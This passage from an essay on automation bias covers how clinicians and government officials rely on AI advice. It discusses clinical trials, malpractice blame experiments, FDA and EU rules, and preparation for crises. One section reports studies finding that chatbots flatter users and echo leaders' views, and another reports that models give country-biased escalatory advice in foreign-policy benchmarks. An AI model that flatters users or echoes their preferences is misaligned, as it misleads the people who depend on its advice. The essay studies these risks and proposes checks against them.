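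Roshanov and colleagues caution that their analysis is observational and should not be read as if it came from direct comparisons. They also counted a trial as a success if it found a statistically significant improvement, however small. The other two reviews offer little support for requiring a reason. Kwan and colleagues found gains 4.8 points larger in systems with this requirement, but the feature did not remain in their final model, and Kouri and colleagues found no clear link between the requirement and uptake.

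The direct evidence still comes from only four trials, and the reviewers rated its certainty as low. Results varied enough across the three trials analyzed later that a modest benefit remains possible. Preferring direct comparisons also means favoring automatic advice, which Roshanov and colleagues had found no clear reason to recommend.

Even if requiring doctors to give a reason for rejecting advice did make them follow it more often, that might not be an improvement. Roshanov and colleagues warn that the requirement becomes dangerous when doctors accept a recommendation just to avoid explaining themselves. The reasons doctors give may also be worthless, like the eye doctor's stock answer to drug alerts.

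A fairer rule would require reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. *Augmentation or erosion?* relays a proposal that clinicians record such reasons, which could not simply be that the AI made the recommendation. This would remove the incentive to accept advice to save effort, but it would create more paperwork, and none of these reviews tested the proposal.

### Following advice more often is not the same as following it well

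A more basic limitation of all four reviews is that they measure how often clinicians use software or follow its recommendations, and both rates can rise when clinicians accept more bad advice.

In the permit example, the official and the AI disagree in 31 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 23 of them. Suppose a new rule leads the official to follow the AI in 80% of disagreements instead of 50%, whether or not the AI is right. Right decisions rise from 77.5 to 82. If the official were right in 23 of the 31 instead, the same rule would reduce right decisions from 77.5 to 73. A study of adherence would report a 30-point improvement in both cases.

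In most of these trials, following the advice was probably right. Nearly 90% of the systems that Kouri and colleagues studied based their advice on guidelines for the disease. But more advice can do harm. Mollon and colleagues mention a trial in which some doctors got standard suggestions for treating heart failure and others also got suggestions based on the patient's symptoms. The second group's patients were hospitalized more often.

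The reviews also left out most of the evidence on over-reliance. All four reviews excluded studies that used only simulated patients, which is sensible for measuring effects on real care. But researchers can't deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so nearly every experiment with planted errors uses simulated or past cases.

We therefore have to judge calibration from smaller studies in which some of the advice was known to be wrong, such as those with German radiologists, Pakistani doctors and dermatologists. Allegheny County's software fault provides similar evidence from real decisions. These studies can show whether people reject bad advice and accept good advice, but each tested only one or two design features.

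### Who gets blamed

An official or doctor may also follow advice because doing so is safer for them. Legal scholars once expected malpractice law to make following AI advice riskier for doctors. Doctors are usually protected if they follow standard care, so the scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* thought doctors would be legally safest using AI to confirm what they already planned to do.

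*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a doctor who gave a cancer patient either a standard dose of chemotherapy or a much higher one, after an AI had recommended one of the two doses. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

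*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so doctors' views matter more there than the public's.

| Dose given and AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
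|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, AI recommended the higher one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Higher dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Higher dose, AI recommended the standard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave. The decline may mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI, but the later experiment also worded the question differently. Some of the differences in the German groups are small enough to be due to chance.

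The ratings don't show that people dislike independent judgment as such. The patient was always harmed, so a doctor who rejected the AI's advice had turned down a better treatment, while one who accepted it had followed bad advice. Participants may have blamed doctors for ignoring advice that proved right. They never judged a doctor who protected a patient by rejecting bad advice, because that patient would have had no reason to sue. A doctor thinking about lawsuits would still learn that following the AI is safer.

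Radiologists face a similar incentive. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In cases involving a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed, and 50% when the AI had also missed it.

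A radiologist has good reason to act on every AI warning, even one that looks false, because a needless follow-up scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. When a condition is rare and most warnings are false, this defensive habit could send many healthy patients for more tests.

When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks that people who know AI is imperfect have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. But in this comparison the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Participants may instead have thought it reasonable to rely on an all-clear that is usually accurate. If so, disclosing error rates could protect radiologists from blame even when they rely too much on the AI's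 all-clears.

The way a radiologist uses AI also affects how jurors assign blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that Bernstein's team later gave 282 mock jurors another case in which the AI had found a brain bleed and the radiologist had not. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% for one who read it both before and after. Jurors may have given credit for the extra care. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that explanation fits poorly because the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding.

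Rewarding a careful procedure seems better than punishing disagreement if the procedure improves decisions, which the experiment did not test. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged a case before consulting GPT-4 did no better overall than those who saw its analysis first.

All these experiments measured what mock jurors thought, and none measured whether doctors changed their behavior as a result. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses. But doctors do worry about blame. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that "it's still going to be the doctor" who is responsible. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

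### Responsibility without the means to judge

Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argue that it is unfair for hospitals to want doctors to use AI to avoid mistakes and also hold them responsible for knowing when the AI is mistaken. They call this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden," according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Doctors often can't see how the AI reached its answer, and Myers summarizes their complaint as "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why."

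The argument is convincing when the doctor has only the AI's answer to go on. Someone with no reason to doubt an accurate adviser will reasonably accept its occasional errors. Punishing them for those errors can't help them spot the next one, and may only make them reject more good advice.

The argument is weaker when a check is available and the person skips it. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship had intelligence related to its manifest. An institution could reasonably hold someone responsible for not comparing the chatbot's answer with that intelligence, if it had given them the time and access to do so.

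Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to take on more of the work by providing checklists for evaluating AI advice, tracking patient outcomes, and offering training in simulations. They did not test these proposals. Tracking outcomes seems the most promising, because doctors could learn from it which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. A checklist would help only if doctors could find the answers to its questions.

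### Nine factors compared

The table combines the pooled reviews with the individual cases. Many of the entries on over-reliance and gaming are tentative because few studies measured either.

| Factor | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Gaming | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm burden | Many false alarms probably increase it | Very few may also increase it, because people stop checking | Users may learn to write entries that avoid warnings | Moderate for under-reliance, weak otherwise |
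| Fit with the task | Automatic advice at the right moment reduces it | Unknown, though automatic advice could increase it | Poor fit encourages it when no truthful answer is available | Few trials, low certainty; focus groups on gaming |
| Order of judgment | Judging first may increase it slightly | Judging first should reduce it, but this is unproven | No evidence | Weak |
| Confidence signals | May increase it if they cast doubt on good advice | Probably reduce it | No evidence | One randomized trial, with planted errors |
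| Explanations | Convincing sources reduce it | Convincing sources for a wrong answer increase it; step-by-step reasoning may reduce it | Could show users which answers win approval | Several experiments, mixed results |
| Training | Unknown | General training does not prevent it | No evidence | Weak; no untrained comparison group |
| Feedback | Learning that a dismissed alarm was right should reduce it | Learning about the AI's errors should reduce it | Scoring people on compliance may encourage it | Weak; mostly interviews and observation |
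| Accountability | Blame for rejecting advice probably reduces it | The same blame probably increases it; having to explain one's reasoning may reduce it | Penalties based on the record may encourage it | Fairly good on whom mock jurors blame, weak on behavior |
| Local ownership | May reduce it | Unknown | Unknown | Weak and conflicting |

The evidence for the false-alarm entry comes more from individual systems than from the pooled reviews. Staff responded to far more TREWS alerts than Epic alerts, and TREWS alerts were more often true. But only 17 of the 122 trials Kwan and colleagues reviewed considered alert fatigue in their design, and those 17 did not show clearly larger gains. Removing alerts may do little if the remaining ones are no more useful.

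Fit depends on what the user is trying to do as well as when the advice appears. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that discourages a powerful antibiotic to limit resistance, when the doctor reading it is mainly afraid that a very sick patient will get worse. Advice about that patient's risk would address the doctor's concern. The software's task seems to matter too. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management*, a 2011 review, found that alerts and reminders improved care in nine of 11 studies, compared with nine of 14 for software that helped with drug doses. There are too few studies to rank the two.

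Asking people to examine evidence may help more than just giving them a link to it, although no study here compared the two. Mollon and colleagues found one trial that isolated the effect of adding citations to electronic reminders, and it showed no benefit. In the dermatology experiment, doctors had to assess each source before giving a final answer, and the sources strongly influenced them.

Training is more popular than the evidence for it warrants. Twenty hours of instruction did not protect the Pakistani doctors from flawed advice, and Patriot crews learned to trust a system with known faults. Kouri and colleagues recorded user training as one of 52 features, but their final model did not include it. Training about a particular system's mistakes might work better than general lessons about AI. The Patriot crews, for instance, could have practiced on cases in which the system had misidentified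 aircraft as missiles.

Feedback can improve people's decisions, but it can also teach them just to make their records look better. The radiologists in the Swedish trial learned whether the women they recalled had cancer. The doctors in Medicare's imaging trial learned whether the software approved of their orders, and some of them responded by entering false reasons. An institution that wants calibrated reliance should tell people how their decisions turned out, including some in which they rejected the advice. Scoring people on how often they agree with the software gives them a reason to agree even when it is wrong.

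Clinicians helped shape TREWS and came to trust it, which suggests local ownership reduces under-reliance. The pooled evidence is less encouraging. An earlier review by Kwan's group found larger gains at institutions with long experience of building such systems, but the 2020 review, which included many more trials, did not find this link. Roshanov and colleagues found that the odds of success were about four times as high when a system's own developers ran the trial. The developers may have known how to make their system work, or they may have been less willing to publish failures. Involving staff is still a sensible way to find faults early, but an institution should have someone other than the developers test whether the system improves decisions.

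## How far the clinical findings carry over to governments in a crisis

A government that used the clinical findings to prepare for a crisis would be relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Doctors and officials in a crisis are both busy experts who get advice they can't fully check.
2. The causes of misuse, such as limited attention, false alarms, anchoring and fear of blame, are not peculiar to medicine.
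3. The conditions under which clinicians came to rely on advice well also hold in a crisis.

If all three are true, what helped clinicians should help officials. The first two alone support only the weaker conclusion that officials will make similar mistakes, not that the same remedies will work. For example, telling people how their decisions turned out is possible only where the results are clear and arrive soon enough to learn from.

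The first premise is mostly true, though the word "experts" is doubtful. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, point out that professionals are usually expert at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. A diplomat who has negotiated for 20 years may never have dealt with a blockade, and may not notice that it falls outside their expertise.

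The second premise has the best support. False alarms outnumber true ones when software searches for something rare, whether in a hospital or at sea. Elected judges, like doctors, worry about blame. Anchoring, in which a first number or opinion pulls later estimates toward it, also occurs outside medicine. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. Both groups then estimate the price, and their estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. Researchers have also found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property sales. But the same cause can have a stronger effect in one setting than in another, so we can't assume that ministers will make errors at the rate measured in doctors.

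### When experience produces sound judgment

The third premise is the weakest, and Kahneman and Klein's paper helps to explain why. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. But they agreed that experience produces sound intuition only when the situation contains reliable cues and people can learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal."

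Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they relied on, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman and Klein think medicine generally offers fairly reliable cues. They put long-term political forecasts at the other extreme, because experts in Philip Tetlock's research did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. But in Tetlock's later tournaments, some people made good forecasts of a year or less and improved with training. Kahneman and Klein compare war to poker, in which a good move improves the odds without guaranteeing success.

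A crisis may therefore contain useful cues, but officials get few chances to learn them. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, it takes about 60 cases scored as right or wrong to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. The hospitals that used TREWS, the sepsis alarm, averaged about nine alerts a day each. The staff of one hospital together therefore saw about 60 in a week, while a head of government may not face that many comparable crises in a career.

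The feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. A government could make the same mistake if an AI predicted an attack, the government struck first, and the other side hit back. The war would seem to confirm the prediction even if the other side had not been planning an attack.

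Confidence is a poor substitute for feedback because people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive. Five reports that all draw on one chatbot's answer would fit together, and could make an official feel sure of that answer even if it were wrong.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about unaided intuition, but their conditions plausibly apply to AI advice too. Knowing when to doubt an adviser is a skill, and people need cues and results to learn it. The clinicians who came to trust TREWS did so partly by watching how it performed on their own patients.

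It doesn't follow that officials should prefer their own judgment to the AI's. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared clinicians' judgments with those of algorithms. The algorithms did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and neither did better in the other 65. Algorithms do better when cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently. But those algorithms needed a stock of similar cases, a measurable outcome and stable conditions. A language model can answer a question about a blockade without any of these. Its answer may be better than the officials' own, but nobody can say how often such answers are right.

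### Clinic and crisis compared

One reply to this pessimism is that many crises do repeat and do produce data. The table includes them in a separate column.

| | Clinic | Military or diplomatic crisis | Epidemic, flood or cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | Many each day | Very few | Many attacks and floods, fewer epidemics |
| Prompt feedback | Often within days | Slow, and silent about the option not taken | Good for forecasts, poor for policies |
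| Known error rates | Measurable, though they vary between hospitals | Mostly unknown | Measurable for forecasts and detectors |
| Agreed right answers | Usually for diagnosis | Sometimes on facts, rarely on what to do | On what is happening, less on whom to protect first |
| Hostile actors shaping the inputs | Rare | Likely | Likely in cyberattacks, rare in floods |
| Political stakes | Usually low | High | High |
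| Advice filtered through staff | Seldom, since the doctor usually sees both patient and advice | Usually | Often |

The lack of agreed answers limits even careful tests of AI advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested what language models recommend in foreign-policy crises. According to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, swapping the countries in 400 multiple-choice scenarios produced 66,473 observations. The benchmark measures how often a model recommends escalation, but not how often its advice is right.

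CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that some models favored escalation and others avoided it, but all eight gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China. Those models are well out of date, so the direction of their bias is weak evidence about current ones. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They say the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

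An adversary who learns what signs an AI system looks for can plant or hide those signs, and the system's past accuracy is then a poor guide to its next answer. Sepsis software has no adversary trying to deceive it. In the Taiwan exercise, Chivvis and Kavanagh considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest. Even if officials recognized it as fake, public anger might already have limited their choices. The experts also found it hard to interpret China's moves when they couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had chosen them.

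Staff can change the advice before it reaches the leader. Suppose an AI's answer includes an important caveat, and three people summarize it in turn, each with an 80% chance of keeping the caveat. The caveat reaches the leader only about 51% of the time. A leader who then accepts the advice too readily may be responding sensibly to a summary that left the caveat out.

The reply is right about a large part of government work. A flood agency can compare its forecast with the river's height within days. A health ministry can do the same with its forecast of next week's hospital admissions. A security team sees so many attempted intrusions that it can measure a detector's false alarms much as a hospital does. For these tasks, the third premise mostly holds.

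An AI's track record is a less reliable guide in the worst cases. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. A flood model may have a long record on ordinary floods and almost none on floods large enough to overtop a dam. Attackers also adapt to detectors, so a detector's past accuracy may not last. And a record of accurate infection forecasts doesn't show that an AI can judge whether to close schools, since that depends on how much weight people give to health, education and income.

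How well the clinical findings apply depends more on the question officials are asking than on the kind of crisis they face. Even a blockade involves questions whose answers someone can check, such as what a ship is carrying or whether a port will reopen by Friday. The findings are a fair guide to how officials will use AI advice on those questions, but a much poorer guide to how they will use it when deciding whether to run the blockade.

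### Rules for advice that nobody has time to check

American drug regulators have already had to decide what to do about advice that arrives too fast to check. A 2016 law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

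The FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this test because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events, but it would enforce them for one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Alarms for sepsis and stroke also count as devices.

This puts the software under the agency's oversight instead of leaving the clinician to catch its mistakes, and it still allows urgent advice. The principle seems sound for governments too. If the person receiving advice won't have time to check it, someone else should test the system beforehand.

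The FDA's current guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and makes a small correction to a version issued on January 6. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 version treated urgency under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software gives. The new version moves it to the fourth without changing the overall approach. The FDA still doesn't define "time-critical," but a government would need to, because almost everything feels urgent in a crisis. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship probably had time to check the answer, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute.

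Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must supply systems the Act classes as high-risk in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article singles out systems that give recommendations for human decisions.

Knowing about automation bias helps little when there is no time to act on that knowledge. Even with time, training did not protect the Pakistani doctors from planted errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that regulators will find it hard to enforce a duty about awareness. Article 14 sets a more concrete rule for identifying people from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before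 anyone acts on it.

Neither law is of much help to a national security council. The FDA regulates medical products, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have also not taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

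### AI that agrees with the leader

Leaders may also get advice that repeats what they already think. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis." Her earlier research found that leaders pay selective attention to evidence about an adversary's intentions.

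Good evidence shows that chatbots tend to agree with their users. A study published in Science in March 2026 tested 11 leading AI systems and found that all of them were sycophantic to some degree, according to Fortune (2026). On social questions, such as who was at fault in a quarrel, AI sided with the user 49% more often than people did, according to a later Fortune (2026) article. For example, if people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, AI would do so in about 60.

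Most of the study's 2,400 participants also preferred the flattering answers. According to Schneier's *AI Chatbots and Trust*, participants rated these answers as more trustworthy and could not tell them from objective ones. That is a serious problem for calibrated reliance, because a leader can't discount flattery that sounds neutral. The problem may grow over time. Dana Calacci, a researcher not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that she had found more sycophancy the longer people used a model.

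The study was about personal conflicts, not foreign policy, and its participants were not heads of government. The closest evidence from professionals is a trial by Everett and colleagues in which GPT-4 tended to repeat diagnoses that doctors had entered first, but nobody has measured this effect with a president.

Sycophancy can also be reduced. The Science study's researchers could modify models to agree less, and even telling a model to begin with "wait a minute" made it more critical (Stanford University, 2026). Human advisers flatter leaders too, and they have careers to protect. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought an AI could help a group by attacking its preferred strategy. But the leader or the staff would have to ask it to do so.

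Staff could check for sycophancy by giving the AI the same facts in two separate conversations, saying in one that the leader favors a strike and in the other that the leader opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the stated preference, the AI is repeating the leader's view. This check takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, though an AI that passes could still be wrong.

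### Arrangements before, during and after a crisis

The table lists arrangements that follow from the clinical findings. The times are rough estimates, since few studies measured them.

| Arrangement | Who has tested it | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Before:** exercises with planted errors | Clinicians and cadets, to measure reliance; not as training for officials | Half a day, a few times a year |
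| **Before:** logged forecasts and scores | Officials have made forecasts in tournaments; effect on their use of AI unknown | A few minutes per forecast |
| **Before:** practice without the AI | Nobody | Little, if part of existing exercises |
| **During:** human judgment recorded first | Clinicians only, with no clear benefit | One to five minutes |
| **During:** visible sources | Clinicians only, with mixed results | Several minutes per important claim |
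| **During:** a separate checker | Clinicians; for officials, only isolated cases | Minutes to hours |
| **During:** few, ranked warnings | Clinicians only | Weeks to set up, then saves time |
| **After:** scoring accepted and rejected advice | Clinicians, as research; not as a remedy for officials | Several days |

Exercises can give officials some of the repetition that real crises don't. The share of the AI's advice that is wrong in an exercise should be realistic. If half of it is wrong, as in several of the clinical experiments, officials may learn to reject too much. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, an exercise needs about 40 pieces to include four errors, so short questions would work better than one long scenario. The organizers should use the AI's own past mistakes where they can, because these may be harder to spot than invented ones. Afterwards they should show officials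 what evidence would have exposed each error.

A forecast log should contain the official's first estimate, the AI's estimate, and the official's final one. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance that a port will reopen by Friday, the AI gives 70%, and the official settles on 60%. If the port reopens, a common method scores each forecast by its squared distance from 100%, which gives 0.49, 0.09 and 0.16 (lower is better). One result proves nothing, but after about 60 the office can see whether its final forecasts beat the AI's, and on which subjects. For its Cosmic Bazaar tournament, Britain asked 1,300 civil servants to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so officials can evidently do this alongside their usual work.

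The case for practicing without the AI rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that AI can erode it, but they don't test this. The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether doctors lose skill from using AI. A better reason to practice without the AI is that it may be unavailable, and in a conflict the enemy may choose when that happens.

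In a crisis, officials should choose among these steps based on how much time they have. An official with an hour or more can write down a judgment and a probability before opening the AI's answer, somewhere the AI can't read them. This did not clearly improve doctors' decisions, so the main benefit may be having a record to score later.

Reports should also show where each important claim came from, whether an AI made the identification, and whether a person compared it with the original evidence. The FDA's advice on medical software is a useful model. The agency recommends telling the user about missing or corrupted data in the case at hand and putting the most relevant information first to avoid overload.

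A separate checker should get the evidence without the AI's conclusion, and should use a different AI or none. Otherwise the second opinion may repeat the first. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the wider danger "algorithmic monoculture," in which people who use the same models also share the models' blind spots. A second opinion isn't always better, so the checker's forecasts need scoring as well. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The CIA then revised its estimates, but many of Team B's claims later turned out to be exaggerated.

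Kahneman and Klein recommend a quicker check called a premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. Officials could do the same with AI advice by assuming that it has proved wrong. Someone reluctant to contradict the leader, or the AI, may find it easier to explain an imagined failure than to object openly. Kahneman and Klein do not report testing the method with AI advice.

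Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. Ranking warnings, and interrupting leaders only for the most serious, would reduce the load. The hospital evidence for this is modest. Someone also still has to review the warnings that leaders don't see, especially if an adversary might try to keep a real threat ranked low.

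A duty officer with one minute to decide can't do any of this, so the checking has to happen beforehand, as the FDA's approach implies. The rules can also limit what anyone may do on the AI's advice alone. An officer might be allowed to raise the alert level or move a ship out of range, but need other evidence before firing. Requiring that evidence does harm only when the warning is true, but then the delay could get people killed. The restrictions on Patriot units in 2003 carried the same risk. Commanders should therefore set the limit separately for each kind of threat.

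After the crisis, reviewers should score the advice officials rejected as well as the advice they followed, and include close calls that ended well. They should keep these scores out of performance reviews, because officials who expect the log to count against them have good reason to enter 50% for everything, or to record their initial judgment only after reading the AI's.
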